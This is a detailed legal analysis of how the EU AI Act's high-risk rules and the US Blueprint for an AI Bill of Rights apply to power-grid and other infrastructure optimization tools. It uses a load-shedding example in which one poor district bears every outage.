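The Commission's treatment of rights has a firmer basis. Under paragraph 185, a component designed solely to prevent non-physical harm, such as an infringement of rights, is not a safety component. This follows from Article 3(14), which mentions only health, safety and property. Even if repeatedly disconnecting the poorest district amounted to unlawful discrimination, that would not make the tool high-risk under point 2. Other points of Annex III exist largely to protect rights, so the gap comes from how the legislators wrote point 2.

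However, the infrastructure chapter's exclusion of non-physical harm is broader than necessary. It leaves out psychological trauma, which the European Commission counts in the product chapter as harm to health if it significantly affects a person's ability to carry on with ordinary life.

Under paragraph 186, providers should also consider whether a redundant system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. Many grids have relays that automatically disconnect feeders when the frequency falls too low, and a company with such relays has a good argument that its load-shedding tool is not a safety component. The Commission does not explain how independent a backup must be. A backup that relies on the tool's forecast or communication link would fail along with the tool and should count for very little.

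### Where the examples draw the line

The draft sorts about two dozen infrastructure examples. The following are the most relevant to optimization tools and their neighbors.

| Sector | Inside point 2 | Outside point 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to observed traffic; giving some road users priority at signals; detecting heavy loads on weak bridges; live translation between control center and drivers | Analyzing traffic flow without changing the signals; predicting maintenance as one of several safeguards |
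| Water | Sensing pressure in water pipes; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas and heating | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance; robots that patrol heating plants |
| Electricity | Guarding the perimeter of a site; detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; forecasting imbalances; warning the control center of likely outages; detecting anomalies for an operator to check |
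| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centers | Predicting network load; managing trouble tickets |

It is fairly clear that a traffic system is high-risk if it changes the lights and not if it only analyzes the flow, but the reasons are harder to follow. The European Commission describes better traffic flow as a key advantage of the control system that gives some road users priority, which sounds like performance optimization. Yet it classes the system as high-risk because a malfunction could cause collisions, gridlock or delays to ambulances. That reasoning applies the failure test in the chapter that is not supposed to use it. If a delayed ambulance counts, it is hard to see why a power cut to a patient's ventilator should not.

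The Commission's traffic examples also don't mention the separate device that normally prevents conflicting green lights, although under the backup rule in paragraph 186 a provider should at least consider it.

The Commission places forecasts outside the high-risk category. It excludes demand forecasting because separate systems handle the core safety functions. Imbalance forecasting is a harder case. It predicts, for instance at 15-minute intervals, whether supply and demand will match, and both grid planners and market traders act on it. The Commission accepts that a malfunction can affect grid stability and so disrupt the electricity supply, but still excludes the forecast because it finds no "direct link" between the system and the harm. Recital 55 gives the disruption of social and economic life as one reason for regulating infrastructure AI, so the exclusion depends on the word "direct",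 which the Commission never defines.

Grid anomaly detection appears in both columns. It falls within Annex III when it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, and outside it when an operator checks the anomalies or uses them to improve the grid later. The distinction between live operation and later improvement makes sense. An operator's presence should not matter, because under paragraph 70 human involvement has no effect on whether a use falls within Annex III. Both examples also involve an operator, since a system that "supports" a decision leaves someone else to make it.

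The outage warning is not high-risk either, although it runs in real time. The Commission reasons that the warning is only one precaution among several and that a false alarm causes no outage. A missed warning is more worrying than a false alarm, because operators who have come to rely on the warnings may not switch loads in time. The Commission itself lists missed detections among the failures that can endanger people.

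The draft is also inconsistent about whether a system can be a safety component if the infrastructure can operate without it. The Commission excludes the traffic-flow analysis partly because traffic systems can function without it. Yet it includes the bridge detector, which it compares to an emergency button, while noting that nobody needs the detector to manage the bridge. Recital 55 supports the second approach, since it describes safety components as "not necessary in order for the system to function". A vendor that shows the network would run without its product therefore has only a weak argument that the product is not a safety component.

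Most of the examples fit a simpler rule. A tool is high-risk if it acts on the infrastructure or monitors for immediate danger without an adequate backup safeguard. It is not high-risk if it informs people who have other ways to keep the system safe. The translation tool doesn't fit this rule, and the perimeter camera doesn't always fit it. Under the rule, a tool that only selects one of three feeders is not high-risk, but a tool that runs the whole disconnection is, unless independent relays provide a backup.

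### The critical-entity condition

According to paragraph 190 of the European Commission's draft, even a clear safety component is high-risk under point 2 only if a member state has identified its operator as a critical entity. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires each member state to identify, by 17 July 2026, the operators whose disruption would seriously affect essential services.

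The Act's text gives weak support to the condition that the operator must be on a government list. Article 3(62) uses the Directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers any asset, network or system necessary for an essential service and does not mention the operator. A feeder that supplies a hospital meets that definition whether or not the government has listed the company that runs it.

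The practical advantage, at least for operators, is certainty. A company knows whether its government has notified it, so a small rural water supplier that has not been notified can stop the assessment here. The disadvantage is that the same software can be high-risk in one city and unregulated in the next, and a member state can narrow the scope of an EU law by identifying few operators.

Classification is harder for vendors, because a provider must classify its system by its intended use before putting it on the market, and some customers keep their critical status confidential. The Commission says that a vendor can choose to meet the high-risk requirements for all customers, and that a critical entity can demand compliance in its contract without giving the reason. This is workable for a large supplier, but a small one has to decide whether to pay for compliance on the chance that a critical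 entity will want its tool.

The company in the example commissioned its load-shedding tool for its own use and knows its own status, so it does not have this problem. A distribution company that supplies a whole city is a plausible candidate for identification. If its government has not listed it, however, the tool falls outside point 2 under the draft, even if the tool opens the switches.

### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

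Article 6(3) exempts some systems that Annex III would otherwise make high-risk. A provider can use it for a system that

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of a completed human activity;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter; or
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

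Meeting one of these four conditions is enough, but the European Commission wants providers to read them narrowly and to keep in mind that they are meant for systems that do not materially influence the decision.

An optimization tool will rarely qualify for an exemption under Article 6(3). A system that ranks or scores its inputs does more than a narrow procedural task, and the load-shedding tool ranks feeders. It also recommends a specific feeder to disconnect, and the Commission does not accept a specific recommendation as a preparatory task. Suppose instead that a dispatcher plans to disconnect feeder C and the tool replaces C with A. This does not count as improving the dispatcher's plan under Article 6(3), because the tool has produced a substantially different plan and changed which customers lose power.

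The third exception could cover a program that the company runs after the winter to check whether dispatchers departed from their usual practice in past disconnections. The company could argue that the program was exempt as long as it informed a proper human review and made no new proposals.

Having a person approve each decision does not exempt a tool, and neither does dividing its software into modules. If a forecast, a ranking and a switching program produce a decision together, the Commission assesses them as one system. A demand forecast sold for general planning can therefore fall outside point 2, but the same forecast becomes part of a high-risk system once an integrator builds it into automatic load shedding.

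No exception is available for a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate or predict something about an individual. A tool that ranked feeders by total load and estimated cost would probably not do this. It would if it used household meter readings to predict which residents were ill or often away from home. A company that added such predictions to make load shedding fairer could therefore lose its exception, although it would need one only if the tool was a safety component to begin with.

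A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its assessment before it puts the system on the market, and national authorities can request that assessment. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The European Union shortened the registration form in 2026 but still requires registration. A provider that decides its tool is not a safety component faces neither requirement. Most optimization tools will probably fall outside point 2 for this reason, so the database will not show how many providers reached that conclusion or whether they were right.

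### Other routes through Annex III

A utility also runs software unrelated to the physical network, and some of it is high-risk on other grounds. The following uses can qualify as high-risk even if the software is not a safety component and the utility is not a critical entity.

Point 4(b) covers AI that allocates tasks to workers based on their individual behavior or personal traits, as well as AI that monitors and evaluates their performance. Many utilities use optimization to assign repair crews. A program that sends the nearest free crew is not covered, but one that learns from past jobs which technicians work fastest and gives them the urgent repairs very likely is. Both programs may have the same objective, such as restoring power as quickly as possible, but one additional input, the technicians' past performance, changes the classification.

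Point 5(b) covers AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons. Recital 58 of the Act lists electricity among the services that people can be denied because of a credit score, so an electricity supplier that scores households to decide who must pay a deposit should expect to be covered. The European Commission excludes systems that assess only companies, using their accounts, and also excludes the assessment of an owner who backs a company's loan. Sole traders count as natural persons, but a system that looks only at their business data does not evaluate them as natural persons. This distinction can be hard to apply when a sole trader's business and household share one electricity meter.

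Emergency dispatch falls under point 5(d), which covers AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending police, firefighters and medical aid. The Act lists these services after the word "including", so a crew that responds to gas leaks might also count. A signal controller that gives an approaching ambulance a green light is better assessed under point 2, because it does not decide which ambulance goes where.

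Point 5(a), on public benefits, is a less likely route to high-risk status. It covers AI that public authorities, or companies acting on their behalf, use to decide whether a person is eligible for essential public assistance. A program that screens applicants for a publicly funded energy subsidy could well qualify. A load-shedding tool does not, because it evaluates feeders rather than applications for assistance. According to the Commission, a company that acts only to meet its own legal obligation is not acting on behalf of an authority, which would also exclude most private grid operators.

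### Adding a use to the list

The European Commission can add to or modify the uses in Annex III without new legislation. Under the conditions in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (COM(2026) 234), a new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Critical infrastructure is an existing area, so the Commission would not need a new area to cover software that decides who keeps power in a shortage.

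The risk threshold would be harder to meet. Anyone who wanted to protect the continuity of supply would have to show how interruptions harm people's health or rights, because inconvenience and public concern are not enough. They could at least argue from fundamental rights here, which the definition of a safety component does not allow, so evidence that outages repeatedly fell on one group of residents would be relevant.

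Many of the member states at the European Commission's consultation meetings in May and June 2025 saw no need to amend Annex III, and seven confirmed this in writing. They generally thought it was too early for changes, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and the guidelines did not exist. The meetings took place about a year before the draft narrowed point 2, so their answers are not evidence of whether governments accept the narrower reading. The Commission must repeat the review every year, but its review of the eight areas themselves is not due until August 2028.

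### Six tools classified

The table applies the draft guidelines and assumes that every operator is a critical entity. Except where noted, it also assumes that the tool is an AI system.

| Tool | Likely result | Reason | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load-shedding tool that selects one of three feeders after the control room has set the amount | Not high-risk; without a trained model, probably not an AI system either | The selection affects cost and who bears it, while others protect the network | Letting the tool decide how much to cut |
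| Load-shedding tool that predicts shortages, sets the amount and opens the switches | High-risk | It limits physical harm by controlling the network directly | Independent relays that would prevent a collapse |
| Power-plant scheduler with a learned approximation | Probably not high-risk | It optimizes cost, and separate protection guards the lines | Removing the full check, or a court that applies the failure test |
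| Traffic-signal controller trained by reinforcement learning | High-risk | It changes the lights, which the draft expressly includes | Possibly a separate safety device, though the draft gives it no weight in this example |
| Pump scheduler with a trained demand forecast | Probably not high-risk | It saves energy while other devices protect pressure and water levels | Relying on the forecast alone to keep the pressure safe |
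| Repair-crew planner that uses technicians' past performance | High-risk under point 4(b) | It allocates work by individual behavior | Using only location, availability and formal qualifications |

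## EU duties of fairness, transparency and accountability, and the exceptions for infrastructure

If the company lets its load-shedding tool predict shortages, set how much load to cut and open the switches, the tool is probably high-risk, and the Act's main duties apply from 2 December 2027. The company has the duties of both provider and deployer because it commissioned the tool and runs it under its own name. A company that buys a finished tool usually has only the deployer's duties, which are much lighter.

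The 2026 amendment changed several of these duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes article by article. The table groups the main duties under three headings, which the Act does not use.

| Head | Duty | Who owes it | To whom | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | National authority, on request | A documented process covering health, safety and fundamental rights, with tests |
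| Fairness | Data governance (Article 10) | Provider | National authority, on request | Records of the data's origin, assumptions, gaps and bias checks |
| Transparency | Technical documentation (Article 11) | Provider | National authority | A complete file before launch, kept for ten years |
| Transparency | Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)) | Provider and deployer | National authority, on request | Automatic records, kept for at least six months |
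| Transparency | Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | Deployer | A text on purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight |
| Transparency | Notice (Article 26(11)) | Deployer | People whom the decisions concern | A statement that the system is in use |
| Transparency | Registration (Article 49(5)) | Not stated | National register | Not stated |
| Accountability | Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26(2)) | Provider designs it, deployer staffs it | National authority | Working controls and trained people with authority to use them |
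| Accountability | Quality management (Article 17) | Provider | National authority | Written procedures, including who in the firm answers for what |
| Accountability | Conformity (Articles 43, 47 and 48) | Provider | National authority and customers | An internal assessment, a signed declaration and the CE mark |
| Accountability | Incident reports (Article 73) | Provider, whom the deployer must alert | National authority | A report within 2, 10 or 15 days |

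### What data checks find and what they miss

Article 10 contains the Act's most detailed rules on bias. The provider must examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and then take suitable measures against them. The data must also suit the place where the tool will run, so a provider that trained a forecasting tool for a Finnish city on Spanish meter readings would have difficulty complying.

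For systems that keep learning after launch, Article 15 adds a separate duty to reduce feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Load shedding creates such a loop. When the company cuts off feeder A, the meters there record no consumption for that hour, and a model trained on the uncorrected readings will underestimate the district's demand for electricity.

These checks would probably not detect the main unfairness in the load-shedding example. Even if the forecast passes all of them, is equally accurate for every district and predicts exactly when the ten shortages will come, the tool disconnects feeder A in all ten. Better data on weather or demand cannot change this, because the objective function sets the cost of an hour's disconnection at 120,000 euros for feeder A, 180,000 for B and 240,000 for C.

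Better data on the value of lost load could change which feeder the tool disconnects first, but would not spread the outages. If a reviewer finds that the customer survey undervalued outages in the poorest district, and the company raises feeder A's value from 4,000 to 5,500 euros per megawatt-hour, the plan stays the same. If the company raises it to 6,500 euros, the tool disconnects feeder B ten times instead. The formula adds up costs but does not account for how often the same people bear them, so one district takes every outage unless two values are equal. To spread the outages, the company has to change the objective function or add a constraint, such as a cap on disconnections per feeder.

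Article 10 may cover the values of lost load, depending on where they came from. If the company fitted a model to survey answers, those answers are training data, and the provider must document what it assumes the answers measure. Documenting this would be useful because what people would pay to avoid an outage reflects their income as well as the harm they would suffer. If an engineer typed in the three values, it is harder to argue that the article covers them. For a system whose developers train no model, Article 10(6) applies the article's duties only to the testing data.

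Article 10 mentions "relevant design choices", but in a list of practices for managing data sets, so it gives little basis for reviewing an objective function. A deployer that controls the input data must also ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty might cover the values of lost load if the tool takes them as input.

### Risk management and fundamental rights

Article 9 is a better basis for questioning the objective function, because it covers the whole system. The provider must identify and estimate the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must add any risks it finds through later monitoring and adopt measures against them. Where technically feasible, it must remove or reduce a risk through design before turning to controls, instructions or training. It must also consider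 whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

A company would struggle to argue that ten disconnections of its poorest district were unforeseeable, because the result follows from three numbers in its own formula. Article 9(3) covers only risks that design or better information could reasonably reduce. That limit would not help the company, because a cap on repeated disconnections is an ordinary design constraint.

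It is less clear that repeated outages infringe a fundamental right. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include social origin and property, but it does not specify how evenly a network must distribute outages. The provider also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds no specific method for calculating risk in the official material, from the 2021 impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines. The provider must test against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but it chooses them itself, so it could measure the forecast's error without ever counting outages per district.

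An infrastructure tool's effect on rights cannot make it high-risk under point 2 of Annex III. But if the tool is high-risk because of physical danger, its provider must also manage its effect on rights.

### Permission to use sensitive data

Some checks for bias need information about the people affected, but EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion and health. Before the amendment, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to find and correct bias. The European Union moved that permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems. Its stated reason is that bias can also come from how a deployer uses a system, and can arise in systems that are not high-risk.

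The new part permits this processing but does not require organizations to look for bias. The processing must be strictly necessary, and it is allowed only if no other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would be good enough for the purpose. The organization must secure the data, restrict access, share them with nobody, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

Article 4a's conditions will be hard to meet for a tool that treats a whole district as one unit, because anonymous statistics for each district are usually enough to check for bias. The company also does not need Article 4a to learn that feeder A serves its poorest customers, since income is not a special category of data. It would need another legal basis for a list of households that depend on medical equipment, because it would want to keep the list and use it in every shortage. Article 4a covers only the detection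 and correction of bias and requires the data to be deleted afterward.

### Transparency toward authorities and deployers

Most of the Act's transparency duties serve authorities and business customers. The provider must complete the technical documentation before launch and keep it current. Authorities can ask for this documentation. They can also obtain the data sets and, on a reasoned request, the source code. Smaller firms may submit the documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission must create.

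The instructions for use matter more to a utility that buys its software. They must state the accuracy the deployer can expect, the conditions that may reduce it, and known circumstances that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The provider must report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate" and supply information that helps explain an output only "where applicable". Providers may use these qualifications to disclose less, so a utility that wants results for each district should ask for them in the contract.

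The Act specifies the minimum contents of logs for remote biometric identification but not for infrastructure, where the general rule covers events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. For load shedding, a useful log would include the forecast, the values of lost load at the time, the feeder selected and any change by a dispatcher. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for this use, because a log from a December shortage could be deleted in June, before anyone could compare it with the next winter's. The retention period must suit the system's purpose, so the company would do better to keep its logs for several years.

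Only Article 26(11) provides for notice to the public. It requires a deployer to inform people when a system listed in Annex III makes, or helps to make, decisions "related to natural persons". It is uncertain whether this covers load shedding. The tool selects a power line, which suggests that the duty does not apply, but each selection leaves thousands of people without electricity. Three other articles expressly exclude infrastructure and this one does not, which is some evidence that legislators meant it to apply. The safer choice would be a short notice on the company's website and bills, which would cost little and need only state that the company uses the system.

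The company's own staff are in a clearer position, because an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Here, those workers would include the dispatchers.

### Human oversight and self-assessment

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The article also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

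Article 14 requires the stop control to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". If a dispatcher stops a power network's load-shedding tool during a shortage and nothing replaces it, no feeders are disconnected and the whole network may fail. A safe state would therefore have to include a fallback, such as a fixed disconnection plan that dispatchers can carry out by hand. Dispatchers also need enough time to act, because an override that takes ten minutes is of little use if the network can collapse in seconds.

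Quality management under Article 17 covers the provider's organization, including its design controls, testing, data management, incident procedures and allocation of responsibility. Smaller firms may simplify parts of it. EN 18286, the standard that took effect in October, gives providers a recognized way to meet this duty.

A substantial modification to an AI system requires a new self-assessment, even if the same company goes on using the system. Changes that result from the system's learning do not require one if the provider planned them and described them in the original assessment. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend outside assessment to infrastructure tools without new legislation, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

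Article 46 contains an emergency exception that a network operator might use. It lets a national authority allow a system into service before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting key infrastructure. The authorization is temporary, and the authority must still conclude that the system meets the technical requirements.

### Serious incidents

A provider must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. Serious incidents are of four kinds: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The report is generally due within 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

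The Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on these reports. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September and asked for examples of overlap with other reporting rules. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets a high threshold for "irreversible". Its examples include the destruction of specialized equipment that is not readily available, contaminated water, and the loss of a substation that would take years to replace. A planned one-hour disconnection falls far below this threshold. A citywide blackout might not meet it either if engineers restored power the next day and nothing was damaged, although any deaths or serious injuries would still be reportable.

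The draft guidance is harder to apply to unfair treatment. Infringements are reportable only if they significantly interfere with Charter rights on a large scale. One of the European Commission's examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes residents of certain neighborhoods, which resembles the treatment of feeder A. But the draft also describes an incident as a deviation that nobody planned or programmed, and the ten disconnections follow directly from the program. Credit scoring can also exclude a neighborhood by design, so the draft doesn't settle whether the disconnections are reportable.

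Many operators will report even less under the Act. Article 73(9) limits the duty to infringements of fundamental rights if other EU legislation already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the Commission's draft applies this limit to critical infrastructure under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for essential services. All other incidents go through the sector's own channel. This avoids duplicate reports, but of the four kinds of serious incident, the draft defines infringements of fundamental rights least clearly. The limit also applies only if the provider itself has an equivalent duty, so an outside vendor without one would still have to report all four kinds.

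After an incident, the provider has to investigate and correct the problem, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. After a blackout, for example, a utility's engineers should not overwrite logs or retrain the forecasting model until the authorities have been informed.

### Complaints, supervision and fines

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority under Article 85, which has no exception for infrastructure. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a particular remedy.

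An equality body may get further, because Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. If the documents do not show whether an infringement occurred, these bodies can ask the authority to organize a technical test of the high-risk system. Under Article 82, the market surveillance authority can order changes to a high-risk system if it finds that the system presents a risk to fundamental rights, even if the system complies with the Act. These powers are probably the best route in the Act to a review of the ten disconnections, although residents cannot use them directly.

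National authorities continue to supervise infrastructure systems under point 2. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive control over some systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, but the 2026 amendment excludes these infrastructure systems from that arrangement. The amendment's explanation refers to cases with specific sectoral supervision.

The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is 15 million euros or 3% of turnover, but fines do not compensate people who lost power because of a breach. Member states write the detailed rules and decide how far their authorities may fine public bodies, such as municipal waterworks and traffic departments. The amendment also made suppliers liable to fines if they fail to cooperate as Article 25 requires.

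### The three exceptions for infrastructure

The Act exempts systems under point 2 from the deployer's fundamental rights assessment, the individual right to an explanation, and registration in the EU database. The articles that create these exceptions do not give reasons for them. The 2026 amendment kept all three, and its recitals do not discuss them. The case for each must therefore rest on the structure of the Act and the nature of infrastructure.

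**Rights assessment.** Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect, the risks to those groups, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints. They must also report the results to the authority. The article excludes critical infrastructure systems (point 2 of Annex III), although network operators would otherwise be obvious candidates for this duty.

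The exception is defensible because point 2 concerns physical safety and Article 9 already requires the provider to consider fundamental rights. But the provider may not know who lives along each feeder, whereas the operator does. Other deployers can reuse parts of a data protection assessment for their Article 27 assessment, but a tool that works with feeders may process no personal data, so its operator may not have to write a data protection assessment either. It is then possible that nobody has to record which groups will lose power.

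Researchers disagree about how much an Article 27 assessment would achieve. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) treats it as a useful model even where the law does not require it, provided that organizations update it and give affected communities enough information to test the safeguards. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that the assessment focuses on potential harm and so addresses fundamental rights only indirectly. Even a weak assessment would help in this case, because a list of affected groups would show that the same district loses power every time.

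**Explanation.** Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of a decision that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The infrastructure exception makes a difference only when an infrastructure decision does affect someone this way, because otherwise Article 86 would not apply in the first place. This undermines one possible defense of the exception, that a grid operator decides about networks and makes no individual decisions.

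Security is a better reason for the exception, since a detailed explanation could expose weak points in a network. But the company could tell residents that it disconnects the feeder with the lowest estimated outage cost, without publishing a map of its substations. Article 86(2) also allows EU or national law to restrict the right to an explanation where necessary, so a complete exception for infrastructure is hard to justify.

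**Registration.** Most high-risk systems in Annex III go into an EU database that the public can search. Article 49(5) requires infrastructure systems to be registered "at national level" but does not specify who must register them, what information they must give or who may see it. Secrecy is easier to justify here because a public list of the AI tools that protect each grid would help an attacker choose a target.

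The Act could have taken the less drastic step of registering infrastructure systems in the secure, non-public part of the EU database, as it does with police and migration systems. The Commission and certain national authorities can see entries there. With up to 27 separate national registers instead, even officials will find it difficult to compare how different countries use the same tool.

Strangely, the exception also means that a less dangerous grid tool may be listed publicly while a more dangerous one is not. A provider that relies on an Article 6(3) exemption must register its system in the EU database even if it is an infrastructure tool, because Article 49(2) makes no exception for point 2. In 2026, the European Union defended registering these exempt systems as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, a reason that applies at least as well to high-risk systems.

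The other problem is in Article 26(8), which forbids public authorities from using a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. Taken literally, it would stop a city from using any high-risk traffic controller, because these are registered nationally instead. This is almost certainly a drafting error, and a sensible authority would check the national register.

### Tools already in service

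Article 111 exempts both providers and deployers of systems that predate 2 December 2027, until the system's design changes significantly. Allowing the tool to open the switches would probably count as a significant change, and could also make the tool high-risk for the first time. A yearly update of the values of lost load probably would not count, and replacing the forecasting model is harder to classify.

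The exemption may discourage improvements. Suppose an older high-risk tool always disconnects feeder A, and the company considers limiting repeated disconnections to make the tool fairer. The company has no high-risk duties if it leaves the tool unchanged, but it would take on all of them if an authority treated the limit as a significant design change. The Commission could remove this problem by stating in its guidelines that changes made only to reduce harm do not end the exemption, though it would have to stop companies from disguising other changes as harm reduction.

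Ownership also matters, because the final deadline of 2 August 2030 covers only systems intended for public authorities. A city's traffic department clearly has to meet it, but a privately owned network company apparently does not, although it provides a public service. Article 27 explicitly mentions private providers of public services, but Article 111, which sets the deadline, does not, so it would be difficult to argue that the deadline applies to them.

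### Duties for AI that is not high-risk

Only a few rules will apply to most optimization tools. Providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly and recognize its risks. The original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as they could. Since the amendment, they do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. A short course for dispatchers on when the forecast tends to fail would be a reasonable measure.

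Article 50 requires disclosure for certain kinds of AI, which will rarely include optimization tools but may include a utility's other software. A chatbot that answers questions about outages must disclose that it is AI unless this is obvious. A company that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about a matter of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. A map of planned disconnections is not subject to Article 50 merely because an optimization tool produced the plan.

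Beyond this, the Act relies on voluntary codes of conduct, which the AI Office and member states are supposed to encourage. The codes could, for example, apply the high-risk requirements to other systems or address harm to vulnerable people. An industry association for network operators could write a useful code on repeated disconnections, but no operator would have to sign it.

Before the amendment, *Being Accountable is Smart* (2024) warned that tools for controlling voltage or frequency could escape the high-risk duties if they did not meet the definition of a safety component. It called this gap questionable given the possible risks to operators and users. The failure test in Article 3(14) might still cover these physical dangers, but it does not cover unfair allocation.

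### The load-shedding tool under both classifications

One version of the tool predicts shortages and opens the switches. In this example, the company puts it into service in January 2028, is a critical entity and has no independent relays. Before launch, the company must prepare the risk file, technical documentation, quality procedures and declaration of conformity, and the tool must be entered in a national register. The risk file should record that the objective function sends every outage to feeder A. The company can add a constraint or document why it judges the remaining risk acceptable. During the winter, trained dispatchers must be able to override the tool, and the company must keep the tool's logs.

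Suppose the forecast then underestimates a shortage, and the network collapses. The blackout destroys a transformer that will take years to replace, and a patient dies when a home ventilator loses power. The Act requires the company to report the transformer's destruction within two days and the death within ten, unless another EU law, such as NIS2, already imposes equivalent duties on it.

A resident of the poorest district receives much less information. The company may have to disclose that it uses the system, and the resident can complain to the authority. The resident cannot demand an explanation under Article 86 or look the tool up in the EU database, and the company does not have to write a fundamental rights assessment that the resident could ask for. An equality body could obtain the risk file and ask the authority to act on it.

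Suppose that Feeder A still goes off ten times, but the control room sets the amount to cut and the tool only selects the feeder, using a trained forecast of when shortages will occur. The tool is probably an AI system but not high-risk. The Act requires the company to support its dispatchers' AI literacy and little else. The company does not have to keep a risk file or logs, notify residents or provide an override. A resident can still complain, but will struggle to name a provision that the company has breached. If the tool makes the same cuts without the trained forecast, it is probably not an AI system at all, and even the literacy duty no longer applies.

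## Applying the Blueprint's five principles to an infrastructure tool

If the load-shedding tool only sorts three hand-set numbers, the company that runs it probably has no duties under the Act. The Blueprint still covers the tool, but it is not binding. Suppose the same company, with the same three feeders, operates in an American city and decides to apply the Blueprint.

### A scope test based on effects

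The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) applies to systems that are automated and have the potential to "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. It defines an automated system as any software or process that uses computation, even in part, to determine outcomes or to make or aid decisions. The definition excludes only "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data storage, which does not influence decisions. The company's data storage would be excluded, but the program that selects a feeder would not.

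OSTP bases the test on effects because definitions of AI change quickly and simple tools can cause the same harms as sophisticated ones. In *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Hendrix, 2022), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Blueprint, said the EU had made "a big mistake" by trying to define AI. His example was logistic regression, which an organization can call AI when it wants to sell a product and something else when it wants to avoid discussing the method. Critics of the European Commission's guidelines have also argued over logistic regression.

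The hand-written solver, the learned approximation and the spreadsheet that sorts three numbers all count as automated systems under the Blueprint, whether or not they "infer". A disconnection list that a dispatcher draws up on paper does not count, even though the dispatcher could also cut off feeder A ten times.

The second part of the test is less clear, because OSTP never defines "meaningfully". Hine and Floridi (2023), in *The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, call the definition of an automated system "too inclusive", since it could describe almost any system a person uses. They accept that the second part would narrow the scope to critical applications if "meaningful" has a real meaning. Tom Quaadman, who signed the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Director Prabhakar* (2022), called the same definition "extremely broad".

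The Blueprint clearly applies when a district has ten outages in one winter, since they repeatedly deprive it of an essential service. Whether it covers a power-plant scheduler that only saves money is doubtful, because residents may notice no more than a small change in their bills. The Blueprint would cover the repair-crew planner for more reasons than the Act, which treats it as high-risk only because of how it evaluates technicians. Under the Blueprint, it also matters which district waits longest for its power to return.

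### Grid controls in the appendix

The appendix, which OSTP also published as a separate page titled *Examples of Automated Systems*, lists "electrical grid controls" and "automated traffic control systems" among systems that affect the safety of communities. It does not mention water, but the list is open-ended, and a city's water supply is a critical resource.

The Blueprint covers the listed examples only "insofar as" they could have a meaningful effect. OSTP wrote little else about networks. The Blueprint's technical companion illustrates the principles with harms in hospitals, hiring, policing and public benefits, but none in a power, water or traffic network. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, concluded in Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections* that the Blueprint gives critical infrastructure "relatively short shrift".

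A utility therefore has to adapt the principles itself, which OSTP allows. OSTP expects others to write detailed standards for each sector, wants measures to be proportionate to the harm, and accepts exceptions that suit the practical needs of a particular use.

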